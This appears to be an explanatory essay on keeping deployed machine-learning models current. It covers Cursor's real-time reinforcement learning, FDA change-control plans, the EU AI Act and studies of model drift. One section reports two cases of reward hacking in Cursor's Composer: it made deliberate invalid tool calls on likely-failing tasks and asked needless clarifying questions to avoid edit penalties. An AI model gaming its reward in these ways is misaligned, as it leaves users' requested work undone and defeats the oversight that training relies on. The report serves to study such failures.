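Cursor releases checkpoints quickly partly because of the kind of training it uses. In a simplified version of Tab's reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25.$$

Training on this reward therefore favours a suggestion only when its chance of acceptance is above 25%.

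To raise the average reward, engineers use a policy gradient. Let $\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$ be the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ takes action $a$ in situation $s$, and let $R(s,a)$ be the reward. With the situations taken as given, the direction of steepest improvement in the average reward $J$ is

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_\theta}\big[R(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\big].$$

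The average is over actions drawn from the current model, which engineers call "on-policy" data. After an update, the model acts differently, so records from the previous version no longer give the right average.

Engineers can reweight old records, but the correction becomes less reliable as the new version diverges from the old one. Suppose the old version proposed a certain rewrite in 1 case out of 1,000 and the new one proposes it in 100 out of 1,000. Each old example of the rewrite must then count 100 times, so a few users' reactions dominate the estimate. If the old version never proposed the rewrite, the old records contain no reactions to it. Jackson and colleagues add that the signal is noisy even with fresh data and needs large batches. They also report that training on stale data raises the chance of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps.

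A simulator can supply fresh data without involving users. When Cursor trains Composer in simulated coding sessions, it sends new weights to the machines running those sessions, sometimes in the middle of a task. Frequent public releases are necessary only when the reward has to come from real people. The company then collects data with each release, and users are the first people outside the company to try behaviour the latest update produced.

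### Two failures of the reward

Training can raise a reward in ways its designers did not intend, which researchers call reward hacking. Jackson and colleagues report two cases in Composer.

One fault involved tool calls, the instructions Composer uses to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid call. Composer began to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, and so avoided a negative reward. The engineers describe these calls as deliberate, but the incentive alone can explain them. If the reward were 1 for success and −1 for failure, an attempt with a 20% chance of success would have an expected reward of −0.6, while a discarded example would count as zero. Cursor fixed the fault by treating invalid calls as negative examples.

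In the other case, Composer could avoid a penalty for a risky edit by asking the user a clarifying question instead, because part of its reward came from the edits it made. Cursor wants Composer to ask questions when a request is ambiguous, but the reward function did not discourage unnecessary ones. The rate of editing would have fallen steeply if Cursor's staff had not noticed the problem through monitoring and changed the reward. Tab is right to do nothing when a suggestion is unlikely to be welcome, but a Composer user has asked for work, which stays undone while the model keeps asking questions.

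### Do users expose the faults?

Cursor's engineers accept that learning from real use creates more opportunities for reward hacking, because a model can exploit a flaw anywhere between the user's screen and the training code. But they argue that a model that cheats in a simulator just gets a higher score, while real users want to finish their work and object when a trick gets in the way. Each attempted hack therefore "essentially becomes a bug report". The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026) reported that Cursor had found reward hacking in Composer 2.5's simulated training, which used synthetic tasks, and had diagnosed it with monitoring tools.

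Their reply also requires that the reward "truly captures what users want". The reward for edits did not do this, and data from real users were pushing Composer towards asking too many questions. Cursor caught the fault because someone was watching the rate of editing as well as the reward. Even when users supply evidence of a fault, the operator has to measure the right thing to find it.

The case for learning in operation is strongest where users notice faults quickly and lose little from them. Composer usually receives feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, and programmers can often undo a bad one. Tab handles 400 million requests a day, or 25 to 33 million in 1.5 to 2 hours. If a new checkpoint gave one extra useless suggestion per 100,000 requests, users would see about 250 to 330 of them in that time and could ignore each one. Missing the same number of sepsis cases would be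 a disaster, even if the developers corrected the model two hours later.

Some programming faults also stay hidden. A user may keep an edit with a security flaw without complaining, so the measures in Cursor's table would count the edit as a success until someone exploited the flaw. In payments, a cardholder may take weeks to report a fraud, and a customer whose legitimate purchase is blocked may shop elsewhere. Stripe puts fraud at about one payment in 1,000 and reports that Radar wrongly blocks 0.1% of legitimate payments. In a million payments, that is about 1,000 attempted frauds and about 1,000 legitimate payments blocked. A model cannot learn from the blocked payments that it was wrong, because they have no outcome.

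Feedback on Composer may become slower too. Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work in the background on longer tasks, with users checking on them every few hours or less often. They think this feedback will be clearer, because the user will judge a finished result instead of a single edit. The longer wait will also give a faulty version more time to do damage before anyone checks its work.

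### The gate before each release

Cursor can reject each new Composer checkpoint before release, so the method it calls "real-time RL" is periodic retraining with a very short interval. The results therefore offer little evidence about learning without such a check.

The cycle is still unusual for a language model. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain wrote that most other providers train on static datasets or paid labellers' work, and release a named model every few months. According to Transformer, if a model were updated after each piece of user feedback, malicious users could easily teach it to be racist, and even well-meaning users would probably make it forget earlier training. Cursor pools many users' responses before each update, which should weaken any one user's influence, and its tests may catch forgetting.

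If tests miss much of what matters in use, as the argument for learning in operation holds, then the gate will also miss some regressions in a new checkpoint. CursorBench narrows the gap between tests and use, but its tasks come from Cursor's own engineers, whose work may differ from that of its customers. Detecting a small regression may also take more test cases than a five-hour cycle allows. When Cursor released Composer 2.5, it acknowledged that existing benchmarks poorly capture communication style and how well the model matches its effort to the task. A checkpoint that became worse in either respect could pass the tests, and Cursor would have to discover the fault from users' reactions.

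## The case for limited changes approved in advance

Cursor tests each checkpoint before release, but it writes the tests itself and can change them at any time. People who hold the intermediate view want an outside authority to settle the tests beforehand. A regulator approves a procedure for changing the model, with limits on what may change, and the developer can then release any version that stays within the limits and passes the tests.

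The earlier calculation about a single update shows what such a procedure could gain. One update in ten was bad, and updating did more harm than good if reversing a bad update took a month. Suppose every candidate must now pass a test that stops 90% of bad updates and wrongly rejects 5% of good ones. The chance that a released update is bad falls to

$$p = \frac{0.1\times 0.1}{0.1\times 0.1 + 0.9\times 0.95} \approx 1.2\%.$$

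With the other figures unchanged, a release has an expected benefit of about 29.7 units and an expected harm of about 6.9, even if reversal takes a month, so the update is now worth making. But this depends on the test catching 90% of bad updates, and the regulator has to judge before any candidate update exists whether the test will do that.

### The US plan for medical devices

Manufacturers generally have to make a new submission to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. The Congressional Research Service (2026), in *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, explains that the agency evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same, which suits AI devices poorly. The FDA proposed predetermined change control plans in 2019, and Congress gave them a legal basis in 2022.

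The FDA's final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), issued in December, recommends that a plan have three parts. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) reports that the agency reissued the guidance on 18 August 2025. The 2025 edition recommends the same three parts. The guidance is not binding, and the plans are optional, as FDA staff explained in a January 2025 webinar.

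A manufacturer submits the plan with the device, and the FDA authorises both together. The manufacturer can then make the listed changes without a new submission. If the manufacturer departs from the plan, the device generally becomes "adulterated and misbranded" in law, and the FDA can seek to seize it or ask a court to stop its sale.

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is software for intensive care. It reads heart rhythm, blood pressure and blood oxygen from a bedside monitor, and sounds an alarm when a patient is becoming unstable. The manufacturer wants to retrain the model on more data to reduce false alarms.

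**Description of modifications.** The manufacturer lists each planned change and the performance the changed device must reach. The changed monitor must have a significantly lower false-alarm rate than the original, and its sensitivity (the share of real episodes that set off the alarm) may be lower by no more than a stated margin. The FDA leaves the figures blank in its example but wants real plans to include them wherever possible. It recommends a few specific changes, each of which the manufacturer can test.

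Three kinds of change may qualify for advance approval: retraining on the same kind of data to improve performance, accepting data from new sources such as another make of scanner, and adapting the device to a subgroup of the patients it already serves. All three must keep the device within its intended use.

**Modification protocol.** This part covers how the manufacturer will make and test each change, under four headings:

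- Data management: how staff will collect new data, decide the correct answer for each case and keep test cases away from the developers. Test data should generally come from different sites than the training data.
- Retraining: which parts of the model may change, and what will trigger the work, such as a set amount of new data or an observed drift.
- Performance evaluation: the measures, statistical tests and pass marks.
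- Update procedures: how the new version will reach users, what the manufacturer will tell them, how it will monitor the device and whether it can restore an earlier version.

The FDA does not prescribe a formula for the monitor's sensitivity test, but a common method runs both versions on the same $n$ recorded episodes. Let $b$ be the number that only the original detects and $c$ the number that only the new version detects. With a margin of $m$, the new version passes if

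$$\frac{c-b}{n} - 1.96\,\frac{\sqrt{b+c-(c-b)^2/n}}{n} > -m.$$

The left side is a cautious estimate of the change in sensitivity, allowing for chance. Suppose the margin is 3 percentage points. With 1,000 episodes, $b=30$ and $c=25$, the estimate is a loss of about 2 points, so the version passes. With 200 episodes and the same proportions ($b=6$, $c=5$), the estimate is a loss of about 3.8 points, and the version fails because the test was too small to rule out a loss larger than the margin.

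The manufacturer also has to compare each new version with both the original device and the latest modified one. If it compared only with the latest, ten updates could each lose one point of sensitivity and still pass, given enough test cases, leaving the device ten points worse. Comparison with the original stops this by the third update.

If the monitor passes, the manufacturer releases it, updates the labelling, informs users and records the change. If it fails, the manufacturer must record the failure and leave the change out, unless an investigation traces the cause to something unrelated to the plan. In that case, the manufacturer may test again.

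In the **impact assessment**, the manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of each change, compared with the unmodified device, and explains how the tests address the risks. For the monitor, a benefit of retraining might be that nurses take alarms more seriously, and a risk might be that the model starts to miss patients who deteriorate slowly. The assessment also covers how the changes affect one another and their combined effect. If the plan also allowed a new brand of sensor, the manufacturer would have to consider how the retrained model would work with it.

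The FDA then describes a change to the same monitor that falls outside the plan. After retraining, sensitivity and false alarms are unchanged, but the manufacturer notices that the model can now predict instability before it begins and would like to advertise this. The plan contains no method for testing predictions of a future state, so the manufacturer needs a new submission. This requirement makes sense even though the new ability looks like an improvement, because a forecast may lead staff to treat a patient who is still stable, and nobody has tested whether that helps.

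### Automatic and site-specific updates

The FDA's guidance also covers devices whose software changes the model automatically, which the agency calls "continuous learning". The agency will consider plans for such devices, but notes that they are more complex. It suggests that manufacturers set limits on the range of automatic updates and discuss them with the agency before submitting. In all six of the guidance's worked examples, however, the manufacturer makes and tests the change.

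Lawyers at King & Spalding doubt that the plans leave much room for a device that keeps learning. In *FDA Publishes Final Predetermined Change Control Plan Guidance for AI-Enabled Device Software* (2024), they point out that each change still requires verification and validation of the entire device. A device that adjusts itself every hour could comply only if its validation were also automated, perhaps by extra software running beside it. They also note that the ISO standard defines continuous learning as incremental training during operation, while the FDA's glossary adds that developers typically validate the changes through a well-defined process. Under the FDA's definition, automatic learning comes close to very frequent periodic retraining.

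*Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* also says that an authorised plan is "not blanket permission for autonomous learning".

A plan can also allow different versions at different hospitals. The manufacturer has to explain which local conditions justify a change, and the labelling has to describe the version in use at each site. In the FDA's example, software recommends ventilator settings, and the manufacturer retrains it for patients with a particular condition who were underrepresented in the original data. The manufacturer checks the new recommendations against patient outcomes and adverse events, then releases the update only at the sites concerned. Local versions can fit local patients better, but the manufacturer has to test and monitor each one separately, with fewer patients to test it on.

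The ventilator example also shows how a planned change can fall outside the plan. The manufacturer retrains the model as intended but has to use a different reference standard, the method for deciding the correct answer in each case. Because the manufacturer can no longer follow its protocol, it needs a new submission. The move from the Sepsis-2 to the Sepsis-3 criteria could have led to a new submission for a sepsis model too, since test results under the old definition would not be comparable with results under the new one.

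### How many plans exist

In a research letter, Patryk Dabek and colleagues identified 794 AI-enabled devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Only 43 of them (5.4%) had an authorised predetermined change control plan (PCCP), according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026).

Dabek's group looked for a list of changes, a protocol, an impact assessment and a way of notifying users, and found all four for 72% of the plans. The FDA may have reviewed the items the researchers could not find, but their absence makes it harder for a hospital to know how a device might change. Among plans with a notification method, 70% used changes to labelling or instructions, which a busy doctor could easily miss, and 33% used a notice in the software.

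The group calls the low uptake a possible missed opportunity and suspects unidentified barriers. Alternatively, many manufacturers may have no significant change in mind that they could describe years ahead. The count alone is not enough to tell these explanations apart or to show whether devices with plans perform better.

One manufacturer has used a plan approved in advance to update Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the updated version had to meet the same targets as the original for sensitivity and specificity (the share of patients without the disease it correctly clears). No patient could appear in both the training and test data. Before release, the developers also had to show that the new version was not unacceptably worse than the old one in patient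 subgroups. The paper describes Fibresolve as a "locked" device, so the plan allowed the manufacturer to replace one fixed model with another faster.

### The European Union's rule

The EU's AI Act takes a similar approach to high-risk systems, which include software for screening job applicants and many medical devices. Before selling such a system, its provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements. Under Article 43(4), the provider must repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change that the provider did not plan in the first assessment and that either affects compliance with those requirements or alters the system's intended purpose.

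Article 43(4) of the Act makes an exception for systems that continue to learn in use. A change to such a system does not count as substantial if the provider determined it in advance, at the first assessment, and described it in the technical documentation.

Article 15(4) also requires the provider to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence the data it later learns from. For example, if a hiring model rejects most applicants from one college, its later training data will contain few examples of them succeeding in the job.

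None of this binds providers of high-risk systems yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system.

The main uncertainty is how precisely a provider must describe future changes. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act does not specify this, and that its concept of substantial modification has no direct equivalent in the EU's medical-device law. A manufacturer may therefore have to judge the same update under two different tests. The paper treats the FDA's plan as the most developed model to borrow from.

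The strength of the guarantee also depends on who checks the plan. The FDA reviews a US manufacturer's plan, while under the AI Act, providers of many high-risk systems, including those for hiring, carry out their own conformity assessment. For these systems, "approved in advance" can mean that the provider approved its own plan, which is a weaker guarantee than an outside review.

### Changing only a removable part

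A plan is easier to write if most of the model cannot change. Engineers can keep the validated weights fixed and let only a separate part vary. If a change goes wrong, they can recover the validated model by removing that part or returning it to its old setting, though this does not undo any harm already done. The FDA asks manufacturers who retrain only part of a device how they will make sure its other functions are unaffected.

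The smallest part of a system that could be approved for change in advance is the decision threshold, the score at which the system acts. If the estimated risks are accurate and missing a case is nine times as harmful as a needless alert, the threshold that minimises expected harm is $1/(1+9)$, or 10%. An operator should move it when the relative harms change, for instance when a ward has fewer nurses to answer alerts. But moving the threshold does not make the model better at telling sick patients from healthy ones. In 2020, the share of patients setting off an Epic Sepsis Model alert each day more than doubled. A higher threshold could have brought that share back to its old level, but the patients were sicker on average, so some of the suppressed alerts would probably have been correct.

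A calibration layer changes the estimated risks themselves. A simple version takes the model's estimate $p$ and adjusts its log-odds with two numbers:

$$\log\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \alpha + \beta\,\log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

Changing $\alpha$ raises or lowers all the risks, and changing $\beta$ makes them more or less extreme. These adjustments can correct label shift. At the hospital where the model estimated a risk of 50% and the true risk was 15.5%, setting $\alpha=-1.7$ and $\beta=1$ removes the error. But as long as $\beta$ is positive, the patients stay in the same order, so the layer cannot fix the ranking if the model places a healthy patient above a sick one.

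Because the layer has only two adjustable numbers, testers can work out in advance everything it could do. Suppose a plan allows $\alpha$ to vary between −1 and 1 and $\beta$ between 0.8 and 1.2. The adjusted log-odds are linear in both numbers, so each patient's highest and lowest possible estimates occur at the ends of these ranges. An original estimate of 10% could become anything from 2.6% to 32%, which is enough to move a patient across most treatment thresholds. Yet the same limits are too narrow for the second hospital, where setting $\alpha=-1$ and $\beta=1$ lowers the 50% estimate only to 27%, well above the true 15.5%. Even with two numbers, it is hard to set limits that allow every useful change but no harmful ones.

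An adapter can correct more. It is a small set of extra weights that engineers train while the original weights stay fixed. A common design adds the product of two thin matrices to a weight matrix $W$:

$$W' = W + BA.$$

If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, and $B$ and $A$ have an inner dimension of 8, the adapter contains 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% as many as $W$. It can learn a new relation between inputs and outcomes, which can change how the model ranks patients. Even a small adapter can have large effects, because its changes pass through the rest of the network and can alter the answer to almost any input. Testers cannot bound these effects by checking a few extreme settings, as they can with a calibration layer. A new adapter therefore needs much the same testing as a retrained model. Its main safety advantage is that engineers can remove it cleanly.

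For language models, the part that can be changed is often outside the network. *RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026) argues that different kinds of learning happen on different timescales and should not all involve changing weights. An assistant may need to remember a user's preference tomorrow and follow a new company policy next week, while keeping the abilities its developers tested last month. When a supplier changes its returns policy, staff can replace the document in a retrieval store, keep the old version and see which document the assistant used. But the store can still contain outdated or deliberately corrupted documents, and an answer with a citation may look more reliable than it is.

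*Context Scaling* (Qiu, 2026) distinguishes four faults that can occur between a fact in the world and the model's decision. The system may have no access to the fact, may distort it in a summary, may fail to select it for the model to read, or may deliver it correctly to a model that then fails to use it. Engineers can often repair the first three by improving the store and the search, but the last depends much more on the model. For example, a newer copy of a returns policy won't help an assistant that reads the right policy but miscounts the days.

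Qiu's paper, which reports no new experiments, cites work by Shao and colleagues in which performance kept rising as the retrieval store grew. In some settings, a smaller model with retrieval outperformed a larger one without it. A retrieval store can therefore improve performance as well as replace outdated facts, at least on tasks that depend on knowledge.

Memory works in the same way for facts about one user or project. It can stop an assistant from repeatedly forgetting a patient's allergy, but it can also preserve a mistake that the assistant then repeats in every later session. Since each user's memory differs, testers cannot examine every combination that will arise.

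### Too loose to guarantee safety?

Defenders of fixed models object that a regulator who approves a plan has not seen the models it will produce. Once a manufacturer makes a change under an authorised plan, the FDA does not intend to review again whether the change was adequate. It asks for a summary only in the manufacturer's next submission for the device, and until then it relies largely on the manufacturer's own tests and on reports of harm.

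The rules for monitoring devices after release are also unsettled. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress has told the FDA to assess whether it needs new legal powers to oversee the performance of AI devices in use. In September 2025, the agency asked the public how best to measure that performance. Some of those involved want the FDA to have new powers, while others consider its existing ones sufficient.

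Supporters can answer that the manufacturer has to choose its pass marks before it sees the results, so it cannot pick a flattering measure afterwards. It must also produce and keep on file the evidence it would otherwise have sent to the FDA. Another rule limits how far an unreviewed change can spread. Many manufacturers bring a device to the US market by showing that it is substantially equivalent to an existing one, and a competitor must compare its device with the version from before any changes under the plan.

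These safeguards work only if the tests measure the right things. Suppose 5% of the monitor's episodes occur in patients with an unusual heart rhythm, and an update cuts sensitivity among them from 90% to 40%. Overall sensitivity falls by 2.5 points, within a 3-point margin. A protocol that tests this group separately, as Fibresolve's did for its own subgroups, would catch the problem, but the update could pass if nobody thought of the group when writing the plan.

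### Too slow for unforeseen change?

Advocates of learning in operation object that a plan covers only changes someone expected. Even expected changes can be expensive. King & Spalding warn that a company may never recover the cost of developing an adaptive device if it cannot agree with the FDA on how to show the device is safe. Fully validating every update also removes much of the speed that made learning attractive.

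The fairest way to judge the speed of preapproved plans is to compare them with a new submission for every significant change. *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a white paper from the surgeons' society SAGES, argues that surgical AI without well-designed plans could face regulatory bottlenecks that delay improvements for patients. A manufacturer can also write a broader plan if it does more testing, some of which it can automate. It can reasonably foresee shifts in disease rates, new scanners and growing data on rare patients, so a plan can cover these changes in advance.

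A pandemic is harder to plan for. In early 2020, a manufacturer with a suitable plan could have recalibrated a sepsis model for the new mix of patients. It could not have added a COVID-19 test result as an input unless the plan allowed for something similar, and no protocol could have specified how to test the model on a disease that nobody had seen. Supporters of plans accept this limit because evidence about a change is scarcest when nobody expected it. The manufacturer can submit a revised plan, and the FDA says it will focus its review on what has changed. Until the agency authorises the revised plan, the hospital can keep using the model, restrict it to patients it still suits or switch it off, as with any fixed model.

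## Do conditions change faster than a model can be revalidated?

A hospital that waits for a regulator to authorise a revised plan may lose a little accuracy or a great deal, depending on how fast conditions change, how noisy the data are and how long testing takes. A model that estimates a single number can show how these factors interact.

Suppose the model tracks a quantity that moves steadily by $d$ with each new observation, and each observation carries random noise with variance 1. If the model averages the last $n$ observations, its expected squared error is about

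$$\frac{1}{n} + \left(\frac{dn}{2}\right)^2.$$

The first term comes from noise and shrinks as the window grows. The second comes from drift, because the observations in the window are about $n/2$ steps old on average, so the estimate lags by about $dn/2$. The sum of the two terms is smallest at $n=(2/d^2)^{1/3}$.

We can compare this moving average with a fixed estimate that was exactly right at the start. After $k$ observations, the fixed estimate has a squared error of $(dk)^2$.

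| Drift per observation | Best window | Squared error at best window | Fixed estimate becomes worse after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 126 | 0.012 | 110 observations |
| 0.00001 | 2,700 | 0.00055 | 2,350 observations |

Adaptation helps when drift is fast relative to noise. At the slower rate, an operator who sees ten cases a day would wait almost eight months before the moving average became more accurate than the fixed estimate. The comparison favors the fixed estimate, though, because a real model starts with some error.

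Fast drift also requires the model to discard old data. A window of 2,700 observations suits the slower drift, but at the faster rate its squared error is about 1.8, roughly 150 times the best achievable. The opposite mistake is less severe, with a window of 126 observations under slow drift giving about 14 times the best achievable error.

### What the general theory adds

The same trade-off holds for models that sort cases into classes. *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift* (Mazzetto and Upfal, 2023) summarises three decades of work on it. Let $\Delta$ be the most that the distribution can move in one step, and let $\nu$ be the VC dimension, a standard measure of how flexible a family of models is. When a model is trained on the latest $r$ cases, noise adds an error of order $\sqrt{\nu/r}$ and drift adds an error of order $r\Delta$. The best choice of $r$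 gives a total error of order $(\nu\Delta)^{1/3}$, and no method can improve on that rate in general.

Because of the cube root, drift that is a thousand times slower reduces this error only tenfold. The best window also grows with $\nu^{1/3}$, so a family of models eight times as flexible needs a window twice as long, which includes more outdated data. This supports Lukas's preference for simple models in unstable fields.

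Operators rarely know the drift rate $\Delta$, but Mazzetto and Upfal's algorithm works without it. The algorithm starts with the newest case and keeps doubling the window until the latest $r$ cases and the latest $2r$ cases differ by more than noise would explain. If the cases are independent, the resulting error is nearly as low as if the drift rate had been known.

Deliberate forgetting conflicts with continual learning's usual aim of keeping everything. *To Retain or to Adapt?* (Lanzillotta, Samiei and colleagues, 2026) compares a learner that trains on all past tasks with one that starts afresh on each task. Old knowledge helps the first learner begin a new task, but it also leaves a lasting bias if the old tasks conflict with the new one. The early advantage matters less the longer the new conditions last, and beyond a certain duration the old data do net harm. A method that kept only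 a window of recent tasks outperformed both extremes under controlled drift. The argument concerns only current performance, so it does not apply where people still need the old abilities.

Old data can become useful again if conditions return, as they might each winter in a children's hospital. For this case, *Data Reuse in Non-Stationary Learning* (2026) shows mathematically that reusing past data reduces noise but wrongly matched data add bias, so the best policy reuses an intermediate amount. A short memory also makes a model easier to attack, because it takes fewer false records to distort it.

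### What a delay costs

Revalidation makes every estimate older. If testing holds back each new version for $L$ observations, the squared error becomes about

$$\frac{1}{n} + d^2\left(L+\frac{n}{2}\right)^2.$$

If testing delays each update by 1,000 observations, the lowest possible error under the slower drift rises from 0.00055 to about 0.0009, which many operators would accept in return for a tested model. Under the faster drift, it rises from 0.012 to about 1.06, which makes the estimate about as unreliable as a single noisy observation. Delayed updates are still better than none, because the error of an estimate that is never updated keeps growing.

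If the largest tolerable squared error is $e$ and the drift per observation is $d$, an estimate that starts out exact stays within tolerance for $\sqrt{e}/d$ observations. With $e=0.01$, that is 100 observations under the faster drift and 10,000 under the slower one. Revalidation keeps pace if it takes much less time than it takes to collect that many observations.

### How fast models have decayed

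In an influential early study, *Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (2022), Vela, Sharp and colleagues measured how model error changes after training. They trained four common kinds of model on each of 32 datasets covering weather, hospital waiting times, flight delays and share prices. Each simulated deployment used one year of training data. They then divided the model's squared error at a random later date by its squared error at the time of training.

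Performance degraded in 91% of the 128 pairs of model and dataset, even though the datasets were chosen for their lack of abrupt changes. The 91% doesn't measure how fast performance degraded, and some models stayed accurate for years. On one dataset, a neural network began to fail after a year of accurate predictions, while a linear regression remained accurate throughout. In other cases the typical error stayed low but the gap between the better and worse results widened, which an average would have hidden. All the models forecast numbers from tables or time series, so the 91% is weak evidence about today's language models.

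*Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* (Williams, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) used 409,307 visits to Perth Children's Hospital in Australia, which admitted about 38 children a day from its emergency department. The model estimates each child's chance of admission on arrival, and the sum of these estimates predicts how many beds the hospital will need that day. The researchers replayed five years of records under ten retraining schedules.

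| Retraining schedule | Average daily error (beds) |
|---|---|
| Weekly | 2.57 |
| Monthly | 2.73 |
| Every two months | 2.88 |
| Every three months | 3.69 |
| Every six months | 3.53 |
| Yearly | 4.08 |
| Every three years | 5.86 |
| Never | 7.69 |

The fixed model's error rose from 2.73 beds in 2019 to 10.6 in 2024, more than a quarter of daily admissions. The weekly model's error in 2024 was about 1.8. The fixed model's AUROC fell much less, from 0.852 to 0.799, so a hospital that monitored only how well the model ranked patients would have underestimated the problem.

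Weekly retraining was not significantly better than monthly retraining. This does not prove the two are equally good, but any difference was small compared with the performance lost by not retraining the model for years. Performance also declined unevenly. The input data changed modestly until January 2022 and much more afterwards, around the time of Western Australia's first large COVID-19 wave, so a retraining schedule based on the first two years would have seemed safer than it was.

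A second study by the same team covered a hospital in the Perth area that treats both adults and children. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* (Williams, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) trained a model on visits from 2016 and 2017 and tested it on the next six years. Without retraining, the model's average AUROC was 0.875, slightly above its score in the training period, but its daily error averaged 7.4 beds. Retraining reduced the error to between 4.0 and 4.5 beds, and quarterly retraining did no better than half-yearly.

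Even the retrained models' bed error rose over the six years. Each retraining used all earlier records, so records from after a recent change made up only a small part of the training data. The team suggests trying different training windows, as the theory recommends under drift, but did not test them.

Language models also perform worse on text from years further from their training data. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) found this on tasks including predicting scientific citations and assigning subject headings to medical papers. It also found that performance dropped more on text written after the training data than on text written before it. Deployed models always face the larger drop, because they are used on text written after their training data. *Temporal Generalization* (2025) compares a model trained once in January 2012 with one updated every month, and the gap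 between them widened over time. The paper also notes, however, that the cost of training large general-purpose models makes frequent retraining impractical.

In security, the update rates above are only indirect evidence of how quickly a model becomes outdated, because a model that had learned general features of malware might stay useful longer than any one detection rule.

### Where retraining gained little

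Some models lose little performance over the periods that matter to their users. *Machine learning and clinician predictions of antibiotic resistance in Enterobacterales bloodstream infections* compares three versions of a model on patients from 2023. The first was trained on records up to 2021, the second was retrained from scratch with the 2022 records added, and the third was updated incrementally with the 2022 records. All three performed similarly. Resistance rates had been fairly stable, so the 2022 records added little new information.

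In Hong Kong, researchers trained a separate model on each year of intensive-care records from 2008 to 2017 and tested all ten on patients from 2018. *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay* reports an AUROC for predicting death of 0.852 for the oldest model and 0.878 for the newest, with the highest score, 0.881, from the 2013 model. Models trained on older data therefore ranked patients by risk almost as well as newer ones, but given the Perth results, their estimates of each patient's risk may not have held up as well.

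*Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift* (2025) also found only a modest gain from newer training data. Closing the time gap between the training and test data improved three kinds of model for tabular data by an average of 1.62%. Such a gain could justify retraining a model that prices millions of products, but it would rarely justify skipping the tests on a medical device.

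### Two experiments at a particle detector

Physicists at CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory, have compared ways of updating a model as the laboratory's instruments wear out. The Compact Muon Solenoid (CMS) records particle collisions, and a fast system called the trigger selects which ones to keep. Data may be permanently lost through an error by a model in the trigger.

Barbone, Brown and colleagues, in *Deployment of ML in Changing Environments* (2024), studied a small neural network that checks whether the trigger has located the main collision correctly. They trained it on simulations of an undamaged detector, then simulated a fault that made the sensors miss some particles, followed by the loss of 1%, 5% and 10% of the detector's strip modules. They tested three approaches:

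- Leave the network unchanged.
- Top up its training on each damaged dataset in turn, at a low learning rate.
- Do the same with replay, mixing in examples from the undamaged detector and from earlier rounds.

The scores are areas under the curve, on the same scale as AUROC.

| Simulated detector | Unchanged | Top-up | Top-up with replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.991 | 0.976 | 0.985 |
| Sensor fault | 0.923 | 0.934 | 0.986 |
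| Fault and 1% of modules lost | 0.926 | 0.944 | 0.987 |
| Fault and 5% lost | 0.891 | 0.925 | 0.979 |
| Fault and 10% lost | 0.890 | 0.906 | 0.984 |

Ordinary top-up training recovered a small part of the lost performance and made the network worse on the undamaged detector. Replay recovered most of the lost performance, with less forgetting. Barbone and colleagues do not report whether the two methods had the same amount of training, so some of replay's advantage may come from the extra examples. The damage was also simulated, so the network had perfect labels, which would be harder to get from a detector in use.

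Replay succeeded here, although fast drift can require forgetting, because the damage changed how a collision appeared in the data but not what counted as a correctly located one. The old examples therefore remained correct training data. If the correct answers had changed, replay would have mixed in wrong ones. The experiment also provides no evidence that tests can be skipped, since each round of training produced a separate version that engineers could examine before using it.

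A second CMS study found that a much smaller update could be enough. Julson, Reinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning via Ensemble-Based Depth-Wise Masked Autoencoders for Data Quality Monitoring*, built a model to detect faulty cells in another part of the detector, the hadron calorimeter. It predicts what each cell should record and raises an alarm when the prediction error is unusual for that cell. They trained it on one run from 2018, then tested it on real data from later in 2018 and from 2022, with artificial faults added.

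The unchanged model missed 45% of dead cells and raised false alarms on 7.9% of normal data. The team then recalculated the usual size and spread of each cell's prediction error from recent clean data, without changing the network's weights. This reduced misses to 0.3% and false alarms to 0.7%. But the new statistics came from the same run as the test data, and a live system would have to wait for someone to certify recent data as clean.

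More elaborate updating helped less than the paper's conclusion implies. An ensemble of models from four runs, with recalculated statistics, missed no dead cells and raised false alarms on 1.2% of normal data. A system trained only on the latest run missed 0.2% of dead cells and raised false alarms on 0.3% of normal data. The ensemble detected slightly more of the subtlest faults. Recalculating the statistics is the most attractive option for an operator who has to revalidate every change, because testers can inspect statistics far more easily than new weights.

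### Sudden breaks

A model has time to learn when conditions drift gradually. After a sudden change, old data may be misleading while new data are too scarce to replace them.

At a health call centre, staffing and skills changed and fewer callers hung up. *Predicting Call Abandonment in a Health Care Call Center* compares models trained before and after the change. On later calls, the older models trained on basic features scored between 0.32 and 0.38, below the 0.5 expected from random guessing. Models trained after the change scored 0.72 to 0.77. Adding data on the centre's operations raised one of the older models to 0.715, which suggests that these data captured part of the change that the basic features missed.

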